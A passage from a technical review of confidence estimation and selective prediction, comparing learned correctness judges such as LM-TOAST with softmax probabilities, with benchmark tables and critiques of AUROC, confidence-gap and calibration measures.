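3. Discard right answers until right and wrong answers are equally common.
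4. Make altered copies of the wrong examples by replacing words with synonyms, inserting or repeating words, swapping neighbouring words, or deleting words.
5. Train the final model on both tasks at once, using the whole training set, the balanced triples and the altered copies.

Chen, Wang and Ji call the first two steps K-fold cross-annotation, where K is the number of parts, here two. The number of triples depends on the size of the training set and the error rate. At the error rates from the earlier study, this method would produce about 4,300 balanced triples for Amazon, 13,000 for Civil Comments and 100,000 for MNLI. The validation sets in that study would have produced about 14,000, 3,300 and 5,300 respectively, so only Amazon would have fewer triples with the new method.

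The final model minimizes a loss with three terms:

L = Lo + Lc + 0.1 × L*c

For example, a half-data model might label the invented review "Tastes fine, I suppose, for the price" as "good" when its true label is "neutral". Lo is the usual cross-entropy loss on the main task, where the right word is "neutral". Lc is the same kind of loss on the correctness task, where the right word is "False" because the model's answer was wrong.

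L*c compares the judge's output on the original review with its output on an altered copy, such as "Tastes fine, I suppose, for the cost". It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the judge gives "True" a probability of p for the original and q for the copy, then

L*c = p log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

This is zero when p and q are equal. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, it is about 0.09, which the weight of 0.1 reduces to 0.009. For comparison, Lc on the original review would be −log 0.8, or 0.22, so the altered copies have a mild influence.

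Chen, Wang and Ji first tried adding the altered copies to the ordinary triples, which had little effect or made the judge worse. They attribute this to the quality of the copies. Deleting a word like "not" can reverse a review's meaning and turn a wrong answer into a right one. L*c only penalizes the judge for changing its score when the wording changes, so it doesn't use the copy's correctness label.

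### How much data, and in what proportions

The design came from pilot experiments, which did use a large validation set. Chen, Wang and Ji trained T5 on the main task, used it to label the validation examples, and then trained it on both tasks together. They varied the number of triples from 10 to 4,000 for sentiment and MNLI, and from 10 to 2,000 for toxic comments. AUROC and the confidence gap kept rising as triples were added, and they usually rose on data from other sources too, with the exception of ANLI.

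They then fixed the total number of triples and varied the share of wrong answers from 10% to 90%. Performance peaked at an even split. In another test, they kept one class fixed and added up to 80% more examples of the other. This hardly helped, and a moderate imbalance often made the judge worse, which is why LM-TOAST discards the surplus right answers. The correction for balanced data shows that an ideal judge's ranking would not depend on the class proportions, so the peak must reflect how T5 learns from a few thousand examples.

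### What the judge learns

The pilot experiments also tested which part of the prompt the judge relies on. Chen, Wang and Ji trained one judge without the classifier's answer and another without the text. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Text and answer | Text only | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon | 89.4 | 84.1 | 70.1 |
| Amazon | SST-5 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 57.2 |
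| Amazon | SemEval | 73.7 | 68.2 | 59.2 |
| Civil Comments | Civil Comments | 87.0 | 83.9 | 5.2 |
| Civil Comments | Hate Speech | 60.4 | 61.8 | 55.7 |
| Civil Comments | Implicit Hate | 64.2 | 63.9 | 37.0 |
| MNLI | MNLI | 78.8 | 79.2 | 39.2 |
| MNLI | HANS | 67.9 | 60.2 | 39.1 |
| MNLI | ANLI | 44.3 | 44.0 | 51.3 |

On Amazon, the full judge beats chance by 39 points, and the judge that isn't given the classifier's answer beats it by 34. On MNLI, the judge without the answer does slightly better than the full judge. It can't check the answer against the text, so its score for a review is the same whatever label the classifier chose. Chen, Wang and Ji conclude that the judge mostly learns which inputs are difficult for the classifier and gives them low confidence.

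This is enough to rank the answers of one fixed classifier, which gives only one answer to each input, but it would not help choose between two candidate answers to the same input. A predictor of difficulty may also become outdated when a developer retrains the classifier and different inputs become hard.

Another possible explanation is that the judge, which has also trained on the main task, could work out its own label from the text and notice when two labels are almost equally likely. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a general sense of difficulty. Later work with larger models has also compared judges that see the answer with judges that don't. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports no consistent advantage for models that predict their own correctness.

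The very low figures in the last column should be read with caution. A judge that sees only the label can give at most one score per label. On MNLI its confidence gap was 0.0 points, so the scores were nearly identical and the AUROC of 39% reflects tiny differences between them. The 5.2% on Civil Comments is harder to explain. With two labels, an AUROC that low requires nearly all the right answers to have one label, nearly all the wrong answers to have the other, and the judge to give the second label a slightly higher score. Reversing the two scores would raise the AUROC to about 95%, higher than that of any method in the study. Either the mix of toxic and harmless comments differed greatly between training and testing, or the published figure is a mistake.

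### Results against softmax confidence

The main experiments compare LM-TOAST with softmax confidence, temperature scaling and label smoothing. Each figure is the average of three runs, with AUROC in percent and the gap in percentage points. Temperature scaling has the same AUROC as softmax confidence.

| Test data | Softmax AUROC | Label smoothing AUROC | LM-TOAST AUROC | Softmax gap | Temperature scaling gap | LM-TOAST gap |
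|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 85.8 | 81.9 | 87.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 42.5 |
| SST-5 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 16.6 | 10.6 | 26.4 |
| SemEval | 71.7 | 70.5 | 73.2 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 20.2 |
| Civil Comments | 90.3 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 14.2 | 22.7 | 51.4 |
| Hate Speech | 62.8 | 62.2 | 65.6 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 12.6 |
| Implicit Hate | 66.0 | 63.9 | 66.0 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 17.3 |
| MNLI | 82.1 | 80.5 | 82.7 | 12.3 | 18.3 | 33.5 |
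| HANS | 51.1 | 46.5 | 60.6 | 2.6 | −1.9 | 11.2 |
| ANLI | 44.1 | 43.1 | 44.0 | −2.3 | −2.9 | −6.7 |

LM-TOAST widens the confidence gap on every dataset except ANLI, often to about three times the softmax gap. AUROC improves much less. On data from the training source, the gains are 0.7 to 1.7 points, and results varied by similar amounts from run to run. On Amazon, LM-TOAST leads by 1.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.1.

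LM-TOAST's largest gain in AUROC is on HANS, where softmax confidence ranks answers no better than chance and LM-TOAST reaches 61%, though with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. On ANLI, all the methods stay below chance, and LM-TOAST makes the gap more negative. Chen, Wang and Ji attribute this partly to how ANLI was made. Its writers kept the sentence pairs that fooled a model, so features that usually mark an easy input may be misleading.

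Label smoothing lowers the AUROC on eight of the nine datasets. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found the same problem, mainly in image classifiers, in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. They explain that when label smoothing spreads a share ε of the target probability evenly over K classes, it lowers the raw score of the chosen class, compared with ordinary training, by an amount proportional to ε(p − 1/K), where p is the true probability that the choice is right. The classifier therefore loses more confidence in its good answers than in its doubtful ones. With ε = 0.1 and three classes, ε(p − 1/K) is 0.067 when the answer is certain to be right and 0.017 when it has an even chance.

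### Why a wider gap can mean little

Chen, Wang and Ji treat the wider gap as a result in its own right. They argue that AUROC doesn't reflect the practical difficulty of choosing a threshold. If right and wrong answers both have confidence close to 1, a small change in the threshold can greatly change which answers pass.

But rescaling the scores can widen the gap without helping to detect any more mistakes. On Civil Comments, temperature scaling raised the gap from 14 to 23 points while the AUROC stayed at 90.3%. On HANS, it changed the gap from 2.6 to −1.9 points, and the AUROC stayed at 51.1%.

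For example, suppose there are two classes, and the chosen class leads the other by 6 in raw score for a right answer and by 3 for a wrong one. The softmax gives confidences of 0.998 and 0.953, a gap of 4.5 percentage points. With a temperature of 3, they become 0.881 and 0.731, and the gap grows to 15 points. With a temperature of 30, it shrinks to 2.5 points. The right answer has the higher confidence in all three cases.

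Medical statisticians call the same measure the discrimination slope. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, classify it as improper, which means a model can get a better expected score by reporting something other than the true probabilities. When they recalibrated a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data from 894 women, the slope rose from 0.509 to 0.525 and the AUROC stayed at 0.911.

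A judge can increase the gap by exaggerating its scores, even when this makes them less calibrated. Score B, the perfectly calibrated score in the invented table of ten predictions, has a gap of 0.05. Replacing every 0.80 with 1 and every 0.60 with 0 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the gap to 0.24 and the ECE from 0 to 0.40.

The pilot results show even more clearly that a larger gap can come with a lower AUROC. On MNLI, the full pilot judge had a gap of 43 points and an AUROC of 78.8%, while softmax confidence in the main experiments had a gap of 12 points and an AUROC of 82.1%. On the film reviews of SST-5, the pilot judge's gap was 29 points against 17 for softmax, but its AUROC was 62% against 79%. The two sets of experiments used separately trained classifiers, which made different mistakes, but the 17-point difference in AUROC on SST-5 is hard to dismiss.

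These figures are also relevant to the earlier study, which reported gaps but not AUROC. Its I-Simul judge learned from validation examples in much the same way as the pilot judge and had similar gaps. So on MNLI and film reviews, the I-Simul judge may have ranked predictions worse than the softmax confidence did, despite its wide gaps.

A developer can deal with the threshold problem more simply by choosing whichever threshold gives the desired accuracy on a small held-out sample, even if it is 0.993. Xia and colleagues recommend this method and note that only the order of the confidence scores matters for abstention.

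### Which parts of the method matter

Chen, Wang and Ji removed one component at a time and retrained the Amazon model. The table gives AUROC in percent, followed by the confidence gap in points.

| Version | Amazon | SST-5 | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LM-TOAST | 87.4 / 42.5 | 79.3 / 26.4 | 73.2 / 20.2 |
| One 9:1 split, no cross-annotation | 87.4 / 27.7 | 67.0 / 8.2 | 72.4 / 8.1 |
| No balancing | 81.5 / 19.5 | 77.0 / 20.5 | 71.7 / 15.9 |
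| No altered copies | 84.4 / 37.9 | 74.1 / 19.7 | 74.1 / 17.8 |
| Weight of L*c raised from 0.1 to 1 | 80.6 / 17.6 | 77.9 / 29.3 | 75.2 / 22.1 |

Without cross-annotation, a model trained on nine tenths of the data labels the remaining tenth, which contains about 2,400 reviews and yields perhaps 430 balanced triples. The AUROC on Amazon is unchanged to one decimal place, although the gap falls by 15 points. On film reviews, the AUROC drops by 12 points. The extra triples from cross-annotation seem to matter most when the test data differ from the training data.

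Each of the other three changes lowers the Amazon AUROC below the 85.8% that plain softmax confidence achieves, so LM-TOAST's advantage on Amazon depends on balancing, on the altered copies and on giving those copies a small weight. Chen, Wang and Ji set the weight to 0.1 without a search, but a developer with a different task cannot assume that 0.1 will work. The larger weight raised the AUROC on tweets (SemEval) but lowered it on Amazon.

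### Judging the answers of weaker models

The triples record whether the two half-data models answered correctly. The developer discards those models and trains the final model on the whole training set. The final model should therefore make fewer mistakes. A triple that marks "good" as the wrong label for a review is true no matter which model gave that answer. But if the judge mostly learns which inputs were hard for the two weaker models, it may give low confidence to inputs that the final model handles well.

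Sharing one training set may also let the model judge predictions by recalling the correct labels. The final model learns from Lo that the invented review is "neutral". When the prompt for Lc gives the predicted label as "good", the model can answer "False" from memory. It can't do this for a new review, because it hasn't learned that review's label. Chen, Wang and Ji don't test for this.

Using more parts would make the labelling models more like the final one, because each would train on more of the data (90% with K = 10). Chen, Wang and Ji tried values of K up to 10 for the sentiment task and found no benefit or a slight decline, so the mismatch may do little harm. More parts also require more computation. Training K models on all but one part each takes as much as K − 1 ordinary training runs, so K = 2 adds one run and K = 10 adds nine.

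That extra run could instead train a second classifier, and the two classifiers' averaged probabilities could serve as the confidence score. Averaging gave the best ranking in Rabanser and Papernot's tests on images. Chen, Wang and Ji omit averaging because the earlier study found little benefit for language models, but that study measured confidence levels and ECE, not ranking. It remains unclear whether LM-TOAST would beat two ordinary classifiers given the same amount of compute.

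They also leave out ECE because their main interest is relative confidence. Balancing distorts the judge's probabilities here as it did in the earlier study, so LM-TOAST's scores need recalibration before they can be read as probabilities of being correct. One aim of the method is to preserve accuracy on the main task, but none of the tables reports that accuracy. The evidence for it comes from plots of accuracy at different confidence thresholds.

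### Abstaining on uncertain inputs

For abstention, the most useful result is coverage, the share of inputs that the classifier can answer while keeping a required accuracy. At 95% accuracy, LM-TOAST raised coverage from 89.8% to 91.3% on Amazon, from 84.7% to 88.0% on Civil Comments and from 69.6% to 71.7% on MNLI. For every 1,000 Amazon reviews, about 15 fewer would need a human check. This improvement is modest, much closer to the small gain in AUROC than to the near-tripling of the gap.

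Coverage improved more on some unfamiliar data. On SemEval, where Chen, Wang and Ji lowered the required accuracy to 85%, coverage rose from 18% to 24%. On HANS it rose from 62% to 79%, but with a required accuracy of only 60%. They left out ANLI because the classifier did so badly on it.

They also report the area under the curve of error rate against coverage, but they compute it as 1 minus the AUROC, so these figures add nothing to the AUROC results. The real area also depends on how often the classifier is right.

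### Detecting adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is text altered to make a classifier give the wrong label. Chen, Wang and Ji used five attack methods on a T5 classifier for toxic comments and collected 1,000 successful attacks from each. They measured how often confidence was higher for an ordinary comment than for an attack.

| Attack | Softmax AUROC (%) | LM-TOAST AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
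| PWWS | 74.9 | 84.6 |
| TextBugger | 79.1 | 86.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 81.1 | 84.6 |
| HotFlip | 83.5 | 88.0 |
| ROCKET | 77.2 | 85.8 |

These gains of 3 to 10 points are larger than those for ordinary mistakes. The altered copies may be part of the reason, because LM-TOAST makes some of them by replacing words with synonyms, as PWWS does. The altered copies all come from examples the classifier got wrong, so the judge could learn to give low confidence to any text with odd wording. That would help catch these attacks, but it might also penalize people who write unusually. The attacks also targeted only the classifier, and an attacker who knew about the judge could look for changes that fool both.

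### Passing inputs to a larger model

In a cascade, a small model answers first and passes its low-confidence inputs to a larger one. Chen, Wang and Ji combined T5-small with T5-base, plotted the pair's accuracy at every confidence threshold and measured the area under the curve. LM-TOAST raised this area from 88.2% to 89.5% on Amazon, from 86.6% to 88.5% on Civil Comments and from 82.0% to 83.9% on MNLI.

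This measure favours judges that give low confidence scores. At a given threshold, they send more inputs to the larger model, which raises both accuracy and computation. A judge that gave every answer a confidence of 0 would send everything to T5-base at any threshold above 0, and would get a good result without detecting any mistakes. LM-TOAST's training on balanced triples tends to lower its scores, so some of the improvement may have come from using the larger model more often. A fair comparison would measure accuracy when each method passes on the same share of inputs, and would count the second run of T5-small that the judge needs for every input.

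### Training with few labels

Chen, Wang and Ji acknowledge that LM-TOAST may not work with few labelled examples. Their example is active learning, where a model starts with a handful of labels and its confidence scores determine which examples people label next. At that stage there are too few mistakes to train a judge. Even with 500 labelled examples, a 10% error rate would give cross-annotation only about 50 mistakes. Softmax confidence, by contrast, is available from the start.

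Another way to get more wrong answers is to collect several answers to each training example. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, do this for question answering with a method called ASPIRE. They first tune a language model on the questions, then generate its ten most likely answers to each one and mark them against the reference answer. Even a question that the model usually gets right can supply several plausible wrong answers. The same model then learns to judge whether an answer is correct, using a soft prompt, which is a short series of trained vectors added to its input. All the other weights stay fixed, so learning the correctness task cannot change the model's answers.

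ASPIRE combines the judge's probability with the likelihood the model gives its own answer, a counterpart of softmax confidence. With OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, the combination ranked answers better than either score alone. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the AUROC was 81.7% for the likelihood, 76.4% for the judge and 84.4% for the two together, so the judge added information even though it was the weaker score. LM-TOAST replaces softmax confidence with the judge's score, and Chen, Wang and Ji don't test a combination of the two.

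ASPIRE also needs a fair amount of data. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, its AUROC was 67% with 1,000 training questions. That is lower than the 71% the same language model reached without any tuning, using a score based on how much several of its sampled answers differed in meaning. ASPIRE's AUROC rose to 74% with 2,000 training questions and 80% with 50,000.

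## Benchmarks that test learned confidence against the softmax probability

LM-TOAST raised AUROC by less than two points on data from the same source as its training data. Chow's rule gives a condition under which no judge could improve on the softmax confidence. Benchmarks on text and images show how close real classifiers come to meeting this condition.

### Chow's rule

In *How to fix a broken confidence estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) trace the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose the softmax gives the true probability of each label for every input, and let m be the largest probability for a given input. The classifier answers with the most likely label, so it is right with probability m, and each answer adds 1 − m to the expected number of mistakes.

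Suppose an abstention rule accepts an answer whose probability m of being correct is 0.6 and rejects another with m = 0.8. Swapping them keeps the number of accepted answers the same and lowers the expected number of mistakes by 0.2. Such a swap is possible whenever a rejected answer has a higher m than an accepted one, so the best rule is a threshold on m, which is the softmax confidence. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for an abstention, answering has the lower expected penalty when 1 − m < c. With c = 0.1, the classifier should answer when m is above 0.9.

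The best score a trained judge could give is the probability that the predicted label is right for this input, which is m again.

A classifier can have ordinary calibration and still fail Chow's condition. Suppose it assigns 0.8 confidence to its answers on two equally common kinds of review, and is right on 95% of one kind and 65% of the other. It is calibrated because 80% of these answers are right, but a judge that distinguishes the two kinds would rank the answers better. Overconfidence that leaves the ranking unchanged, however, does not harm abstention.

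A judge can therefore help only if the softmax ranks answers in the wrong order. This can happen when training distorts the probabilities more for some inputs than for others, or when an input belongs to none of the known classes. For example, a classifier of sport, politics and business articles has to divide a probability of 1 among those three topics even when the article is about cooking. It can also happen when the test data come from a new source, where the probabilities learned in training no longer hold, but a judge trained on the old source has the same problem.

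### Seventeen text datasets

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) compared softmax confidence with several alternatives on 17 datasets in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a small language model, separately on six of the datasets. In SNLI, MNLI and DNLI, the model classifies how two sentences relate (entailment, contradiction or neutral). In QQP and MRPC, it judges whether two texts mean the same thing, and in SQuAD, it answers questions about a passage. They tested each model on data from the training source, on data from other sources, and on adversarial data such as PAWS, whose sentence pairs use the same words in different orders.

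One alternative was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier up to 30 times with random parts of the network switched off and combines the outputs. Another was label smoothing. The other three were judges trained on held-out answers marked right or wrong:

- Calib C is a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. For the sentence-pair tasks, its inputs are the lengths of the texts, the softmax probabilities and the predicted label.
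- Calib R is a random forest with the same inputs and a graded target. A right answer with a softmax confidence of 0.9 has a target of 0.95, and a wrong one has a target of 0.05.
- Calib T is a second BERT-base that reads the text itself. It is the closest of the three to the T5 judges of Chen and colleagues, although Varshney and colleagues don't mention giving it the classifier's answer.

The measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average error rate (risk) over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Suppose there are ten answers, seven right and three wrong, with all the right ones ranked first. The risk is 0 for the first seven, then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10 as the wrong answers are added, and the average is 6.5%. In a random order, the expected average would be 30%.

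The table shows the area in percent for four of the six training sets, with 30 runs for Monte Carlo dropout.

| Training data | Test data | Softmax | Dropout | Calib C | Calib T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | Same source | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| QQP | Other sources | 31.7 | 23.6 | 31.1 | 38.3 |
| QQP | Adversarial | 60.9 | 62.5 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| SQuAD | Same source | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 14.7 |
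| SQuAD | Other sources | 46.7 | 44.4 | 45.9 | 60.3 |
| SQuAD | Adversarial | 33.7 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 47.9 |
| MNLI | Same source | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| MNLI | Other sources | 16.5 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 26.1 |
| MNLI | Adversarial | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 35.8 |
| DNLI | Same source | 7.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| DNLI | Other sources | 53.6 | 53.7 | 52.4 | 53.6 |
| DNLI | Adversarial | 51.9 | 53.2 | 52.9 | 58.1 |

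No method beat the softmax confidence in all 18 comparisons, which covered six training sets and three kinds of test data. Calib R beat it in 12, Calib C and Monte Carlo dropout in 11 each, and Calib T in only 4. The wins were usually small. Dropout beat it on all six training sources, but by less than one point each time. Calib C beat it on data from other sources for all six training sets, by 0.6 to 2.3 points.

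Most of these gains reversed on adversarial data. Varshney and colleagues write that every method did worse than the softmax probability on that data, but in their own results for SQuAD, dropout and both random forests did about half a point better. On the other five training sets, dropout and Calib C both did worse than the softmax probability.

The largest gain for a trained judge came on DNLI, where Calib C cut the area from 7.4% to 3.9%. The classifier was right on 94% of its "entailment" answers and 91% of its "contradiction" answers, but on only 76% of its "neutral" answers. Calib C received the predicted label, so it could learn to assign lower confidence to "neutral" answers. Here the softmax distorts some answers more than others. Correcting this may not require a judge, since label smoothing alone reduced the area to 5.1%, and adding a fitted constant to each label's raw score might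 also help.

Calib T did much worse than the softmax in most comparisons. Varshney and colleagues suggest that the text of misclassified inputs rarely differs much from that of correctly classified ones. The random forests' task was easier because they started from the softmax probabilities and only had to correct them. This result doesn't apply directly to LM-TOAST, which uses a prompt, a balanced dataset and joint training. But it is another reason to doubt that the wide confidence gaps in Chen and colleagues' study came with a better ranking.

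### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers have run larger comparisons on image classifiers. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested confidence scores on six image datasets. The test images included some from the training source, some from unfamiliar subgroups, some with added noise or blur, and some from new classes. None of the published methods beat the softmax baselines across the full range of tests.

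The comparison includes ConfidNet, a model trained to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. With a conventional image network, ConfidNet did worse than the softmax on photographs from wildlife cameras, where its area under the risk–coverage curve was 14.3% against 6.2% (lower is better). It did slightly better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 0.53% against 0.56%. It did best on slides of human tissue, with 0.5% against 1.0%, although results on that dataset varied a lot between runs.

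ConfidNet's results also show why AUROC can mislead. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the softmax averaged over 50 dropout runs, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would have chosen ConfidNet. But averaging also made the classifier more accurate, so the averaged softmax let through fewer mistakes overall, with an area of 0.52%.

New classes were the main exception to the softmax's success. The softmax depends only on differences between raw scores, so the scores 2, 1 and −0.5 from the invented review give the same probabilities as −8, −9 and −10.5, although the lower scores might mean that no label fits. The largest raw score does reflect how low the scores are. It often did better than the softmax on images from unrelated classes, but it did worse on most of the other tests.

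Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding can weaken the softmax baseline. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with 32 bits, so very confident predictions round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this lowered the softmax AUROC from 94.9% to 85.9%. Computing the softmax with 64 bits, or dividing the raw scores by a temperature first, avoids most of the loss. Without such a fix, a learned confidence score could appear to beat the softmax by nine points only because of rounding.

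Cattelan and Silva looked for better confidence measures that use only a classifier's raw scores. They tested 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their preferred method divides the raw scores z by their p-norm, (Σ|z|^p)^(1/p), and takes the largest result as the confidence. Doubling all the raw scores would push the largest softmax probability closer to 1, but it leaves this confidence unchanged. With this method, how well a classifier could abstain depended almost entirely on its accuracy. So even where the softmax ranks answers badly, the raw scores may already contain a better ranking, and the developer needs held-out labels only to choose p.

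Some selective classifiers have an extra output trained to decide when to abstain. In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng and colleagues (2023) attribute these methods' success to better training of the classifier rather than to the extra output. They got better results by using the classifier's own scores to decide when to abstain. Better classifier training may also explain the results of I-Simul and I-Iter, which classified slightly more accurately after training on correctness examples.

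Held-out mistakes can also improve the softmax directly. In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) train a classifier, collect its mistakes on a validation set, and then continue training with two losses. They use cross-entropy loss on the training data and the correctly classified validation examples. On the mistakes, they train the classifier to give every label the same probability, so the target for the misclassified review would be one third each for "good", "neutral" and "bad". On four datasets with shifted test data, this method did better than six other methods for abstention. It uses the same kind of data as a correctness dataset but needs no second run at test time.

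### Why training on labels gives honest probabilities

Most of these classifiers learned only from labelled examples. Recent language models also go through post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why cross-entropy training tends to produce calibrated answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of its answers on a group of two-choice questions, but only 60% are right. Its average loss is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence, can lower its loss. They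 assume that pretraining finds such adjustments when they are easy to learn.

Rewarding a model for right answers trains it towards complete certainty, even when its usual answer is right only 60% of the time. If it picks that answer with probability q and the other answer otherwise, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1.

The adjustment that lowers cross-entropy is easy only if the model can predict its answer before it starts to write. This is simple for a one-word label, because the first word is the answer. It is much harder with chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning first.

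Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 responses to each question and took the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, regardless of size. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Pretrained models that used chain-of-thought on mathematics were underconfident, because the most common answer was usually right but many samples disagreed with it.

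### What post-training does to label probabilities

Multiple-choice tests are closer to ordinary classification because the answer is a single letter. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of the chosen letter on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Among the post-trained models, the average ECE was 16% for Qwen3-8B, 24% for Gemma-3-12B and 13% for Llama-3-70B. GPT-4o had an ECE of 21% on medical exam questions.

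Luo and colleagues also compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the medical questions. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers with cross-entropy, the ECE was 14.9%. Adding direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, worsened it to 25.1%. A further stage of reinforcement learning barely changed it, to 25.2%.

Their recalibration method needs no labels. They choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to those of a pretrained model, using only questions on which both choose the same answer, because otherwise the pretrained model's confidence relates to a different answer. This lowered GPT-4o's ECE to 7%. They also report higher accuracy among answers above any given confidence threshold, but fewer answers pass the threshold when confidence scores are lower, so the higher accuracy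 is not evidence that the scores rank answers better.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested the label probability as a measure of confidence on four tasks: yes-or-no questions about a passage, news topics, commonsense questions and sentence completion. Across five post-trained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, AUROC, which measures ranking, ranged from 68% to 86%, and ECE, which measures calibration, ranged from 2% to 36%. GLM-4-9B had an ECE below 9% on all four tasks, so post-training does not always ruin calibration.

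The softmax probability has to be calculated over only the permitted labels. For Gemma-3-4B on the yes-or-no questions, the unadjusted probability of the answer had an AUROC of 46%, worse than guessing. Dividing it by the total probability of the permitted labels raised the AUROC to 79%.

Xie and colleagues then took Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it in three ways on the same data, including with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The table shows the results in percent, averaged over the four classification tasks.

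| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 79.5 | 16.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 88.7 | 85.7 | 2.2 |
| GRPO | 85.5 | 77.8 | 13.9 |
| DPO | 87.5 | 79.1 | 12.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO all made the model more accurate, but only supervised fine-tuning improved how well the model's confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. GRPO and DPO lowered the ECE mainly because accuracy rose closer to the model's confidence, which was already too high.

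T5 became overconfident after supervised fine-tuning because training continued after its accuracy had levelled off, which would explain why its results seem to conflict with these. The benefit of supervised fine-tuning may also be limited to the tasks in the training data. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned and tested on the same seven tasks, whereas Luo and colleagues tested a general-purpose supervised Llama model on medical questions. A developer who fine-tunes a classifier on its own task and stops before it overfits can reasonably use the softmax probability as a measure of confidence.

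### Label probability against a self-evaluation prompt

Xie and colleagues also used a self-evaluation prompt, a form of P(True) answered "Yes" or "No", but only for open-ended questions, which have no fixed list of labels. Before further training, its average AUROC for Qwen3-4B was 82% on three such tasks, compared with 79.5% for label probabilities on the classification tasks. The tasks differ, so these figures can't be used to tell which score is better.

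*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same mathematics questions. Five models wrote out their reasoning and then a final number. The probability of that number was a poor guide to whether it was correct. For Qwen3-8B, the ECE was 4.2%, 19.0% and 2.8% on three datasets, equal to its error rates, as it would be if confidence were always 100%. Once the model has written its reasoning, the final answer mostly restates the conclusion, so the model gives it a high probability even if the reasoning is wrong.

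P(True) had a lower ECE than the answer's probability in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, but only the two Llama models improved much. On a set of difficult arithmetic problems, the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62% to 33%, while the other three models improved by about one point or less. Averaging the probabilities of all the words in the response, including the reasoning, beat P(True) in 12 of the 15 combinations and needed no second prompt, but its ECE for Llama-3.1-8B on the difficult problems was still 46%.

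Ma and colleagues corrected much of the calibration error with about 50 labelled examples, using isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy. But if nearly every score is close to 1, the curve can do little more than replace them all with the model's overall accuracy, which lowers the ECE without helping to identify wrong answers. A curve fitted to Llama-3.1-8B on easy problems lowered its ECE on hard ones by 21 points, but a curve fitted on hard problems raised its ECE on easy ones by 19 points.

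### When a trained judge is worth trying

The softmax probability is the better starting point when a classifier gives one label, was trained on examples of its own task and will be used on similar text. To check for room to improve, a developer can compare accuracy across labels, text lengths and topics among held-out answers with similar softmax confidence. If accuracy hardly varies, a judge has little to learn from those features. If it varies as much as it did between the labels in DNLI, a small judge that receives the softmax probabilities along with those features is probably a better choice than one trained from scratch on the text.

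A judge that reads the text helps more when the classifier reasons before it answers, or when post-training has pushed the classifier's label probabilities so close to 1 that they retain little of their original ranking. The judge still needs examples of the classifier's mistakes on the kind of text it will be used on. For text from a new source, labelling a few hundred examples and comparing both scores on them is safer than assuming that either ranking will still hold.

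## Large language models trained on graded answers

The softmax confidence requires a short, fixed list of possible answers. A language model that answers in its own words can name the third US president as "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" or a whole sentence, and each version gets only part of the probability. The correctness task avoids this problem because "Is this answer right?" has two possible answers, no matter how long the original answer is.

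### Asking an untrained model whether its answer is right

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested P(True) on models that had not been trained on the correctness task. The models had 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, and the tasks included trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and short Python programs. A model first answered a question, then received the question again with its proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True), the probability it assigned to "(A)", was its confidence in the answer.

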